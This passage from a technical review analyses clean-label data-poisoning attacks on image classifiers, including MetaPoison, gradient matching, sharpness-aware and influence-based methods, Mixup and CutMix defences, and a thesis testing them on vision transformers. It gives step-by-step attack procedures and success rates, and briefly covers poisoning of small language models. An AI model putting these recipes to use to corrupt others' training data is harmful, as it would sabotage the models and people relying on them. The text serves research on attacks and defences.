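Feature collision is hard to improve on when the victim downloads a published encoder and freezes it. The attacker has the same encoder, its features stay fixed during training, and computing the poisons takes only ordinary gradients through it. The features do change if the victim fine-tunes the whole encoder, and if the victim trains from scratch, the attacker also has no published copy to work from.

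### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the bilevel problem but shortened the training run to two steps. Starting from a partly trained surrogate with parameters θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇θL(θ₀, δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇θL(θ₁, δ)

and then changes the poison δ in the direction that lowers A(θ₂), the attacker's loss after those two steps. This is the backward recursion for the exact metagradient with T = 2, so the attacker keeps two or three sets of parameters in memory instead of thousands.

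Huang and colleagues stopped so early partly because numerical errors in the gradient grow with each extra step, a problem REPLAY has since mostly removed. Their other reason, that the victim's training run will differ from the attacker's, still applies. They found that even with two steps, a poison computed on a single surrogate worked on that surrogate at that point in its training but failed on new models.

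They therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages of training:

1. Train the surrogates for different lengths of time, from 0 epochs for the first to 23 for the last. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)
2. Look two steps ahead from each surrogate with the current poison, and average the 24 values of the attacker's loss.
3. Differentiate this average with respect to the pixels, update the poison and clamp it to the perturbation bound.
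4. Train every surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any that has reached the end from new random weights.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 sixty times. A poison that still works after this has to move models toward the attacker's goal both early and late in training, from many different starting points.

The attack was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. When the victim fine-tuned a small network whose starting weights the attacker knew, about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough for the attack to succeed every time. Huang and colleagues also plotted the poisons' feature vectors and found them far from the target's, so a defender who looks for frogs with dog-like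 features could miss them.

The attacker can use almost any loss, so the method can do more than make the model assign a dog to the class of the poisoned images. In one variant, Huang and colleagues altered other pictures of birds so that the model no longer recognised one particular bird. In another, they poisoned images from all ten classes.

Making the poisons takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues count 2 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image, and about 6 GPU-hours to make 500 CIFAR-10 poisons. A later paper by several of the same researchers also includes the clean training in step 4 and the initial training of the surrogates, for a total equivalent to 8,893 epochs. The total should be 8,916, because the initial training adds up to 0 + 1 + … + 23 = 276 epochs, not 253.

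### Matching one gradient

The attack in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) imitates the trivial attack, in which the attacker adds the dog photo labelled "frog" to the training data. At each step, the victim would then update the parameters using the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled photo, ∇θA. A clean-label attacker can alter photos of real frogs until training on them gives a similar gradient.

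Let a = ∇θA be this target gradient, and let g be the sum of the training gradients of the poisoned frogs. Geiping and colleagues minimise

B(δ) = 1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖),

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Unlike feature collision, this involves the parameters of every layer.

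The cosine ignores length, which is useful because gradients vary enormously in size during training, so poison that matched the length at one moment would not match it later. When Geiping and colleagues matched the full gradients instead of only their directions, the success rate on a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) fell from 91% to 61%. On unusually thin versions of the same network, however, matching the full gradients worked better.

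The attack runs as follows:

1. Take one trained clean model and keep its parameters fixed throughout.
2. Choose the frogs to poison and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
3. Compute g, and change the pixels in the direction that lowers B. Clamp the result, and repeat 250 times.
4. Start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest B.

The attacker never trains a surrogate on the poisoned images. Each update involves only those images, so an attacker with 500 poisons processes 500 × 250 × 8 = 1 million images, equal to 20 epochs of CIFAR-10. Each image takes more computation than in ordinary training, but the total is hundreds of times smaller than MetaPoison's. The attacker needs the victim's clean images only to train the clean model, and for large datasets somebody has usually published such a model.

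### When is alignment enough?

A two-parameter example shows how alignment helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker's loss is A(θ) = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²) and the current parameters are (3, 4). The loss is then 12.5, and its gradient is a = (3, 4). The victim takes one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1, and the attacker can influence only the direction of the training gradient.

| Training gradient | Cosine with a | New parameters | Attacker's loss |
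|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (2.6, 3.7) | 10.2 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (2.6, 4.3) | 12.6 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | (3.4, 4.3) | 15.0 |

All three gradients have length 5, so the victim moves equally far with each. With the aligned gradient, the victim lowers the attacker's loss without computing it. But too long a step can still raise that loss. At a learning rate of 2, the aligned gradient takes the parameters to (−5, −2), past the minimum, and the attacker's loss rises to 14.5.

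Geiping and colleagues prove a general version. Let γ be the angle between ∇A and the training gradient ∇L, and let C be a constant that limits how fast ∇A can change as the parameters move. One step of gradient descent then gives

A(new) ≤ A(old) − η‖∇A‖ ‖∇L‖ cos γ + η²C‖∇L‖²,

so the attacker's loss falls whenever

ηC < cos γ · ‖∇A‖ / ‖∇L‖.

(The proposition in the main text has the ratio of the two lengths upside down, but the proof in the appendix has it the right way up.)

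The proposition also states that ∇A shrinks to zero if the cosine eventually stays above some fixed positive number, so the victim would end up at a stationary point of the attacker's loss. This doesn't follow from the stated conditions. In a counterexample with a single parameter, L = ½θ² and A = ½(θ + 10)², and training starts at θ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients point the same way at every step and the attacker's loss keeps falling, but training converges to θ = 0, where ∇A is still 10. The mistake in the proof is to treat every step as about as long as the condition allows. Alignment therefore guarantees that the attacker's loss falls, but training may end before the loss has fallen far enough to change the label.

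The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker maximises their cosine similarity at one fixed set of parameters, but the victim model passes through thousands of other parameter settings during training, usually from a different random initialisation.

The attack also departs from the theory, because the proposition is about the gradient of the whole training set, whereas B measures the alignment of the poisoned images alone. Suppose that in the example above, 1% of the images are poisoned and their average gradient is (4, 3). They contribute 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 to the inner product with a. If the clean images have an average gradient of (−0.1, 0), they contribute −0.30, and the step raises the attacker's loss. If their average is (−0.05, 0), they contribute −0.15, and the step lowers it. A small share of poison can thus determine whether the attacker's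 loss falls only when the clean images' gradients nearly cancel out.

Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine while training two ResNet-18s, one clean and one poisoned. It was positive at first for both models. It then turned negative for the clean model, as expected when a model learns to tell dogs from frogs, but stayed positive for the poisoned one. So the assumption can hold well enough in a real training run, though the method doesn't guarantee it.

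### How well does gradient matching work?

Geiping and colleagues compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%. They chose ten pairs of a target image and a poison class at random, and trained eight victims from scratch for each pair. The table gives the share of victims that classified the target as the attacker's chosen class.

| Attack | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
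| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.5% | 1.25% |

On ResNet-18, these rates correspond to 72, 34, 3 and 1 of the 80 victims. Feature collision did surprisingly well on the shallow network but very poorly on the deeper one. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Geiping and colleagues put the two feature-collision objectives into their own framework and ran MetaPoison without the subtle colour shifts it normally adds to its perturbations. They also used ε = 16 for MetaPoison in both columns, because it did worse at 32.

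The ranking doesn't hold on every dataset. Aghakhani and colleagues cite an independent benchmark in which Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32% against victim models trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Gradient matching did much better than Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark.

Most people who train image models randomly shift, crop and flip each picture every time the model trains on it. This data augmentation can ruin a pattern that depends on exact pixels. Gradient matching succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim alone used it. Geiping and colleagues then applied random shifts, crops and flips to the poison at each update and differentiated through them to get the gradient with respect to the original pixels. This raised the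 success rate to 91.25%.

Gradient matching also succeeds less often when the victim trains for longer. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the ResNet-18 experiment but trained the victims for 160 epochs instead of 40, and gradient matching succeeded 72.9% of the time. Smaller perturbations lowered the rate to 35.4% at ε = 8 and 10.3% at ε = 4. The 90% figure therefore depends on fairly short training and fairly large perturbations.

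On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used published pretrained models as surrogates instead of training their own. With a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack succeeded against 80% of the ResNet-18s they trained from scratch. They trained only ten of these victims, one for each pair. The budget amounts to about 640 images, all from one class of about 1,300, so the attacker has to alter about half of the class, compared with a tenth of a class in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

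Making the poison took less than 4 GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days, at least 3,000 times as long.

They also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a model on uploaded images without revealing how. They used one target image, a budget of 0.1% and a larger perturbation bound, ε = 32. In all five training runs the attacker's class was among the model's top five predictions, but it was the top prediction in only one.

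The attack is more robust to limited knowledge of the victim's data. In another ImageNet test, the surrogate and the victim each trained on a different random half of the images, so the victim also missed about half of the poison. The attack still succeeded in four of five runs. This suggests that the method doesn't require Peery's assumption that the attacker knows the entire training set, though the assumption is convenient for an experiment.

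A different architecture is a bigger obstacle. Geiping and colleagues computed poison on a ResNet-18 and tested it on a standard CIFAR-10 benchmark with ε = 8. It worked on 45% of ResNet-18s but only 8% of VGG11s, an older kind of convolutional network. When they computed the poison on six surrogates, including two VGG11s, it worked on 35% of VGG11s.

### Why are second derivatives still necessary?

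Gradient matching avoids both the Hessian and the long chain of training steps, but its objective contains a gradient, g, and the attacker has to differentiate it again to find out how to change the pixels. By the chain rule, the derivative of B with respect to the perturbations is

∇δB = −(∂g/∂δ)ᵀu, where u = (a/‖a‖ − cos γ · g/‖g‖) / ‖g‖.

Here ∂g/∂δ is a table of second derivatives showing how each colour value affects each entry of the gradient. For DeiT-Ti and 500 CIFAR-10 images, it would have about 8 trillion entries. The attacker avoids building it by holding u constant, taking its dot product with g, and differentiating the resulting number with respect to the pixels.

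If the attacker replaces u with H⁻¹∇θA, the same calculation gives the implicit metagradient of a fully trained model, up to a constant factor. Apart from gradient scaling, gradient matching therefore amounts to assuming that the training loss curves equally in every direction. It is also roughly what MetaPoison would compute if it unrolled only one very small training step.

Ordinary training stores the intermediate results of each layer on the way forward, because it needs them to compute the gradient on the way back. The attacker has to store the intermediate results of the backward pass too, since they differentiate through both. In a transformer, this memory has three parts:

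- **Parameters.** The model, a, g and u each need one number per parameter. Together they take about 80 MB for DeiT-Ti and 1.4 GB for the Base vision transformer, however long the victim trains.
- **Token vectors.** Every layer stores several vectors for each token of each image, so this part grows in proportion to the batch size and the number of tokens.
- **Attention weights.** Every head in every layer compares each token with every other, so this part grows in proportion to the batch size and the *square* of the number of tokens.

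For a batch of 100 images and 4 bytes per number, one copy of the attention weights takes up the following amount of memory:

| Image size (tokens) | DeiT-Ti | Base vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (5) | 0.4 MB | 1.4 MB |
| 64×64 (17) | 4 MB | 17 MB |
| 224×224 (197) | 560 MB | 2.2 GB |

Differentiating twice requires storing several such copies, unless the software recomputes the weights. So an attack that fits easily in memory at 32×32 may not fit at 224×224 with the same model and batch size.

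A larger poison budget need not require more memory. The attacker can compute g in small batches, work out u, and then go through the same batches again to get the pixel gradients. This gives exactly the same result as processing all the poisoned images at once, but takes an extra pass over them.

### Preparing for a different victim

Gradient matching computes the poison at one set of parameters, and the victim ends up with another. An attacker can use more surrogates, but each one adds to the cost. He and colleagues instead look for the worst model near the one they already have. They replace the attacker's loss A(θ) with

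max A(θ + s) over all shifts s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ.

A poison that works for the worst nearby model should also work for many others. The name "sharpness-aware" comes from a training method that uses the same idea to avoid sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters greatly increases the loss. Finding the true maximum is difficult, so He and colleagues approximate it by moving the parameters a distance ρ = 0.05 along ∇A. They then use the gradient at the new point as the target and run gradient matching as before.

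The extra work is negligible, and it helps most when the perturbations are small. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1%, the success rate rose from 72.9% to 80.1% at ε = 16 and from 35.4% to 48.4% at ε = 8. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 62.1% to 86.8% at ε = 8. Computing the poison on one surrogate took under three minutes. Using eight surrogates took ten times as long and raised the CIFAR-10 rate at ε = 16 by another seven percentage points.

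The sharpness-aware version helps less when the victim uses a different architecture. With poison from a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded on 42.9% of VGG11s and 36.2% of pretrained vision transformers, and the sharpness-aware version added about five points to each. A weight shift of 0.05 can't turn one architecture into another, so the smaller benefit makes sense. Two victims trained from different random weights also end up much further apart than that, so it is a little surprising that the method works so well. Victims that fine-tune the same published encoder probably stay closer together, so the approximation should suit them better.

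### Choosing the images as well

In the attacks so far, the attacker picks which frogs to alter more or less at random. Influence functions can guide that choice. They use the implicit formula to estimate how the trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang used them in their 2017 last-layer attack, on the same dog-and-fish task that Shafahi and colleagues later used. The attack changed the prediction on 57% of the test images by altering one training image for each, and on 77% by altering two.

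Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, scaled this up to ten classes and all layers. They trained a very small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs and used the EK-FAC approximation in place of the full Hessian. For each target, they then:

1. selected the 100 training images with the most negative influence scores for the attacker's goal, which is 0.2% of the data;
2. altered them with the same double differentiation as in gradient matching, but with u replaced by the curvature-corrected gradient (G + λI)⁻¹∇θA, where G approximates the Hessian and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable;
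3. went back to the model as it was after nine epochs and repeated the tenth on the altered data.

They ran this for 200 test images and all ten possible target classes. The probability of the target class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of experiments in which the target class was the top prediction rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one of the ten classes was already the top prediction for each image. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack made the target class the top prediction 547 times, or 30% of the time.

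The choice of images mattered, since altering 100 random images had a much weaker effect. Adding random noise of the same size to the selected images did almost nothing. Replacing the selected images with 100 mislabelled copies of the target worked better than the attack did, so the clean-label restriction made the attack less effective.

These results are not comparable with the 90% for gradient matching. Victim models in *Witches' Brew* started from random weights and trained for 40 epochs, while the victim model here started from nearly finished weights and trained for one. Rosser and colleagues found that the effect faded when they retrained for longer, and say there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. Their setting is closer to that of someone who briefly fine-tunes a known model. Poison computed on one architecture sometimes worked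 on another, but weakly.

Rosser and colleagues also tried the attack on small text transformers, with less success. In a language model with 8 million parameters, the attack made the chosen word more likely, but it made that word more likely than the correct one in only about 0.1% of cases. They attribute this partly to errors in EK-FAC and partly to the difficulty of making small changes to words. Only the EK-FAC errors would affect a vision transformer.

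EK-FAC also did poorly in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. *Delta-Influence*, which uses influence functions to find poison after an attack, reports that EK-FAC often fails to trace a model's odd behaviour back to the poisoned examples that caused it. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call influence-based poisoning of deep networks an open challenge, because influence functions are unreliable when the loss isn't convex.

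Even so, a rough estimate may be good enough to choose which examples to alter, if the attacker uses a better method to decide how to alter them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) separates these two decisions for language models. It selects fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, then compares reweighting them with rewriting their responses.

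## Do these attacks work on vision transformers?

Gradient matching can poison a small vision transformer. Peery ran Geiping and colleagues' attack unchanged on DeiT-Ti, starting from the model's public weights. The attack succeeded against every victim in one setting and failed in another. Peery took the failure as a sign that vision transformers are naturally robust to poisoning, but the two settings differ in so many ways that the architecture may have had little to do with the result.

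### One failure and two successes

The attack failed under the training recipe that Touvron and colleagues recommend, which blends pairs of training images together and then distorts the results further. Peery used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, and enlarged the images to 384×384 pixels, or 576 patches. The attacker altered 50 images, 0.1% of the training set, with ε = 32. The surrogate trained on clean data for 10 epochs. The victim started again from the public weights and trained on the poisoned data for 15 epochs, but it did not give the target image the attacker's label.

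Peery had already tried an easier version of the attack to see whether this model could be poisoned at all. The victim model trained on clean data for five epochs, the attacker computed the poison from the model's exact parameters at that point, and training then resumed on the poisoned data for five more epochs. This attack worked, and the model classified a photo of a cockroach as a camel.

A real attacker would rarely have that kind of access. But this test used the same dataset, image size, budget and augmentation as the failed one, and differed mainly in how far the victim's starting parameters were from the ones the attacker had used. When a victim resumes training from the attacker's own parameters, the matched gradients have their full effect in its first steps. If the result is reliable, neither the architecture nor the heavy augmentation rules out poisoning. However, Peery trained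 only one victim in each case, so either outcome could be luck.

For the dog-and-frog experiment, Peery switched to CIFAR-10 at its original 32×32 pixels, used a budget of 1%, and limited augmentation to random flips and crops. All eight victim models labelled the dog photo "frog", and the attacker's loss was close to zero after as few as six epochs. The clean model's accuracy was 73%, and the poisoned models' accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 74.1%.

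| | Poison inserted midway | Poison from the start, heavy augmentation | Poison from the start, light augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Image size (patches) | 384×384 (576) | 384×384 (576) | 32×32 (4) |
| Poisoned images | 50 (0.1%) | 50 (0.1%) | 500 (1%) |
| Restarts when computing the poison | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Epochs on poisoned data | 5 | 15 | 40 |
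| Victims fooled | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 8 of 8 |

All eight victim models trained on the same 500 poisoned frog images and had the same target photo. The eight successes therefore show that one attack still works when the random seed changes, but they provide little evidence of how often the attack would work on other photos.

The victims also got more than a quarter of the test images wrong, whereas *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports about 94% accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A model with low confidence on many dog images is probably easier to push into an error. Peery, who suspects something similar, found that enlarging the images to 96×96 raised clean accuracy to 86%, while an attack confined to three quarters of each image fooled only one victim in three.

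### Is the transformer naturally robust?

Peery argues for natural robustness by comparing the failed DeiT test with published results on other models. One is the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, which Peery counts as a success although it fully worked in only one of five runs. Another is the 80% success rate against ResNet-18s on ImageNet, but that attacker altered half of a class, compared with a tenth in the DeiT test.

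The dog-and-frog result suggests the opposite. The attack succeeded eight times out of eight, which is no worse than the 91% that Geiping and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This comparison isn't fair either, because Peery's attacker had twice the perturbation bound and knew the victim's starting weights. Neither test has a baseline, because Peery didn't train a convolutional network under the same conditions.

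The small budget might explain the failure even if the architecture played no part. In a later experiment on CIFAR-10, Peery again altered 50 images and used only light augmentation, and plain gradient matching fooled none of three DeiT victims. This test doesn't exactly match the earlier one, because 50 images are 1% of the frogs in CIFAR-10 but 10% of a CIFAR-100 class. Still, it shows that the attack can fail on this model even without image blending.

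### How mixing images disturbs the poison

The heavy recipe includes three techniques that people use mainly to improve accuracy. **Mixup** replaces a training image with a weighted average of two images, and does the same to their labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.6, a frog blended with a truck gets the label "60% frog, 40% truck". **CutMix** pastes a rectangle from one image onto another instead, and weights the labels by area. **Label smoothing** takes a little probability away from the correct label and spreads it over all the classes. With ten classes and the usual setting of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. (The thesis says that every class received at least 0.1, which can't be right for ten classes, because nothing would be left over for the correct one.)

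The attacker computes the perturbation δ for the image x + δ with the label "frog", but under Mixup the victim trains on a different image with a different label. Because the usual classification loss is linear in the label, the gradient splits into two parts:

∇θℓ(x̃, ỹ) = λ∇θℓ(x̃, frog) + (1 − λ)∇θℓ(x̃, truck)

Only the first part uses the label the attacker planned for, and it too is computed from the blended image. Blending shrinks the perturbation to λδ, so at λ = 0.5 a change of 32 levels becomes 16. The perturbation is also mixed with a truck image, which changes how the network responds to it. The partner image can change each time the victim draws the same frog, for example from a truck to a horse.

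A linear classifier on raw pixels shows how much blending images can weaken the attack. The loss gradient for the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)x, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c the label. If an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the pattern δ on a poisoned frog image contributes (0.1 − 1)δ = −0.9δ to the gradient for the "frog" weights. When the image and its label are blended equally with those of a truck, the pattern contributes (0.1 − 0.5) × 0.5δ = −0.2δ, less than a quarter as much. It also contributes −0.2δ to the gradient for the "truck" weights, which doesn't help the attacker.

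CutMix leaves the perturbation at full strength in part of a poisoned image and removes it from the rest. In a vision transformer, some tokens then contain none of the perturbation, and the others exchange information with tokens from another image. When 0.1% of the training images are poisoned, that other image is almost always clean, so a victim who applies CutMix to every batch rarely trains on a nearly intact poisoned image.

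*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), the preliminary version of *DP-InstaHide*, offers a geometric explanation for why mixup helps. A targeted attack has to make the model answer "frog" in a small region around the dog photo, even though the images nearby are dogs. Mixup trains the model to change its answer gradually between any two training images, which tends to remove such regions.

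### The comparison at a 0.1% budget

Peery's last experiments come closest to isolating the effect of mixing. They used DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, with the usual dog photo as the target, 50 poisoned frog images and ε = 32. Peery compared plain gradient matching, which picks the frogs at random, with one version that picks the frogs whose pixels the attacker's objective is most sensitive to and another that picks those whose gradients are already closest to the attacker's. Peery trained the victim models with either light augmentation or a combination of Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing.

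The table gives the attacker's average loss at the end of training. In brackets is the probability of "frog" that corresponds to that loss.

| How the attacker picks the frogs | Without mixing | Victims fooled | With mixing and smoothing | Victims fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.652 (0.02%) | 0 of 3 | 4.442 (1.2%) | 0 of 3 |
| Steepest effect | 3.047 (4.7%) | 0 of 3 | 3.789 (2.3%) | 0 of 3 |
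| Closest gradient | 0.197 (82%) | 3 of 3 | 3.130 (4.4%) | 0 of 2 |

Mixing and smoothing stopped the only attack that had worked. The attacker's loss rose from 0.197 to 3.130, and neither of the two victims tested was fooled (the computing job ran out of time before the third). For plain gradient matching, however, the attacker's loss fell from 8.652 to 4.442, which, taken at face value, means the defence brought this attack closer to success.

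Label smoothing probably explains the fall. A model that is confident the photo shows a dog can give "frog" a probability near zero, which makes the attacker's loss very large. Smoothing trains the model to give each wrong class a probability of about 0.01, where the loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. The measured loss of 4.442 is about what we would expect if the poison had hardly affected the model. Mixup also discourages extreme confidence. Peery doesn't report the attacker's loss for clean models, which would show whether this explanation is right.

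But smoothing can't explain why the strongest attack failed. Even with smoothing, a completely successful attack would have given "frog" a probability of about 0.91, for a loss of about 0.1.

Based on these results, Peery recommends Mixup and CutMix as a defence. But five victims and one dog photo are limited evidence, and the experiment applied all three techniques together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also used a budget at which plain gradient matching failed anyway. Peery didn't repeat the comparison at 1%, where the attack had fooled all eight victims.

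### Mixing doesn't always stop gradient matching

Borgnia and colleagues, who include several of the designers of gradient matching, tested Mixup against this kind of attack on convolutional networks two years before Peery's thesis. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with ε = 16, trained ResNet-18s from scratch, and compared an attacker who ignored the victim's augmentation with one who adapted to it. Peery describes the thesis as the first such evaluation of Mixup, which may be true for vision transformers.

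| Victim's augmentation | Attacker ignores it | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup with two images | 45% | 73% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% |
| Mixup with four images | 5% | 55% |

Ordinary two-image Mixup therefore left the attack working about half the time, and CutMix did even less against an attacker who hadn't prepared for it. Four-image Mixup nearly stopped an unprepared attacker, but an attacker who adapted to it still succeeded in more than half of the trials. These are averages over only 20 trials, which may be why adapting to CutMix appears to have made the attack less effective. On ImageNet, two-image Mixup lowered the success rate from 90% to 50%, and four-image Mixup lowered it to 30%.

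Mixup and CutMix weaken some attacks more than others. Each cut the success rate of the original feature-collision attack from 80% to 5%. For the version that surrounds the target with several poisons, the success rate fell only from 95% to 70% with Mixup and to 50% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference to the original attack crafting each poison independently, which means mixing can easily disturb it.

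Peery's attacker adapted only partly to the victim's image mixing. The surrogate trained with the same mixing, but the matching objective in the thesis uses unmixed images. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of their attack's success against flips and crops by differentiating through them, and Borgnia's results suggest that an attacker could do the same with Mixup. The attack's failures on DeiT may therefore overstate how well mixing protects the model.

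### Later tests on transformers

Tests of clean-label poisoning without a trigger are still hard to find for vision transformers, especially for CLIP, DINO and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. Gradient matching remains a standard benchmark. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence against it and six other attacks, but it too uses small images, from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

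The most informative later test is in *Data Taggants*, where Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) wanted to give dataset owners a way to prove that somebody had trained a model on their data. They used gradient matching to hide a mark in the images, so that any model trained on them would give chosen labels to a set of secret pictures. Most of these pictures were random noise, but they also tried ordinary test images, which makes the method almost the same as targeted poisoning. They trained DeiT-Small (21 million parameters) from scratch on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 16.

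When both the surrogate and the victim used light augmentation, the victim's top prediction for an ordinary test image was the chosen label 15% of the time, and the label was among its top ten predictions 60% of the time. Under a heavy recipe with Mixup and CutMix, these rates were 0% and 27.5%. The top-ten rate fell to zero when training ran for 800 epochs instead of 100.

This agrees with Peery's finding, and the experiment used a larger model, a much larger dataset and ten target images instead of one. But the heavy recipe also added blurring, greyscale and colour changes, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing either. The 15% also isn't comparable with the 80% for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, because Bouaziz and colleagues divided about 1,280 altered images among their ten targets, while Geiping and colleagues used about 640 for one.

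A simpler test in the same work shows that the heavy recipe doesn't make DeiT-Small immune to poisoning. When Bouaziz and colleagues added copies of the target images with the wrong labels, using the same budget, the victim models predicted the chosen label every time. With a tenth of that budget, they did so 57.5% of the time. The model readily learns a false label when it trains on the target itself, but it resists the indirect attack, in which the attacker only adds faint patterns to correctly labelled images.

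He and colleagues also tested whether poison computed for one architecture works on another. Poison computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded slightly less often against pretrained vision transformers than against VGG11s. But VGG11 is a convolutional network like ResNet-18, so the gap may reflect that similarity as much as any greater robustness in the transformers.

Researchers have tested indiscriminate attacks more. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that its attack also harms vision transformers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) poisoned CIFAR-10 for victims with a self-supervised Base vision transformer encoder, and found that its conclusion from ResNet encoders still held. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) included a vision transformer among its victims when testing unlearnable examples,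 which are images altered so that models trained on them learn little of use. These results show that transformers aren't immune to poisoning in general, but they provide little evidence about whether an attack can change one answer and leave the rest alone.

### Architecture or training recipe?

Bouaziz and colleagues also provide the closest match to a direct comparison. They marked ImageNet using a surrogate with light augmentation, then trained victims of the same architecture with the heavy recipe. This time, the secret pictures were random noise. The table shows how often the victim's top ten predictions included the chosen label.

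| Transformer | Success | Convolutional network | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 12.5% | ResNet-18 | 55% |
| DeiT-Small | 32.5% | ResNet-34 | 30% |
| DeiT-Medium | 47.5% | ResNet-50 | 37.5% |

The results for the two families overlap, and those for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 varied by around 30 percentage points between training runs, so they are poor evidence that transformers as a class resist poisoning. Peery's model, DeiT-Ti, did have the lowest figure, so it may be unusually hard to poison for reasons specific to that model. Poison made for one family also rarely worked on the other, with success rates of 7.5% to 12.5% across both directions.

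The training procedure can greatly change an attack's effect even when the architecture stays the same. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18s on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. With one kind of perturbation, a victim that trained every layer reached 14% accuracy on clean test images, while one that loaded pretrained weights and froze the first two of its four blocks reached 79%. They tested only convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether freezing the early layers of a transformer would help as much.

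Early studies of test-time adversarial examples similarly disagreed about whether transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *MIMIR* (2023) describes one in which the answer depended on the attack. In 2021, Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-Small with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, using the same training recipe for both. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the difference in robustness to adversarial attacks disappeared once the ResNet had the augmentation and optimiser normally used for transformers. The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual images, so the architecture mattered for some kinds of robustness.

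Poisoning is a different attack, so the answer could be different. Testing this would require fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet and a pretrained DeiT of similar size on the same data, with the same augmentation and budget, and attacking each on many target images. Peery's experiments ran on a university computing cluster, so this should be feasible at CIFAR scale.

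## What happens when only some patches or images are altered?

Plain gradient matching fooled all eight DeiT-Ti victims when the attacker altered 500 randomly chosen frog images, but none of three when the attacker altered only 50. Peery's main contribution, Attack with Choices for Transformers (ACT), is a method for making a limited set of changes more effective. The attacker first picks which frog images to alter and which patches to alter in each, then runs gradient matching within those limits.

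The patch limit was inspired by test-time attacks, some of which fool a vision transformer by changing only a few patches of the input.

### Gradient matching behind a mask

ACT keeps the objective of ordinary gradient matching: the attacker minimises B, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the target gradient a and the poisoned frogs' summed gradient g. The difference is that patch masks now confine the perturbations in

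g = Σᵢ ∇θℓ(xᵢ + mᵢδᵢ, frog),

where ℓ is the training loss on one image. The procedure is:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. Score every frog in the training set and keep the n highest.
3. Score the patches of each chosen frog, and build its mask from the k highest.
4. Run gradient matching with the noise set to zero outside the mask. Each update is δᵢ ← δᵢ − λmᵢ∇B, where λ is the step size and ∇B the gradient with respect to δᵢ. After each update, clamp every entry to the range from −ε to ε.

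The thesis prints the update in step 4 with a plus sign, which would raise B and turn the two gradients away from each other. The sign is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text describes gradient descent. As an example of the clamp, suppose ε is 32, one entry of δᵢ is 30, and B falls as that entry rises. A step of 4 raises the entry to 34, and the clamp brings it back to 32.

### Picking the patches

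Peery tests three rules for choosing patches. One scores patch j of frog i by

vᵢⱼ = ‖pⱼ∇ₓB(xᵢ)‖,

where pⱼ is a mask for that patch alone and B(xᵢ) is the matching objective for that frog alone, before any changes. A high score means that small changes to the patch would quickly change B. A second rule averages these scores over all the chosen frogs and alters the same positions in every image.

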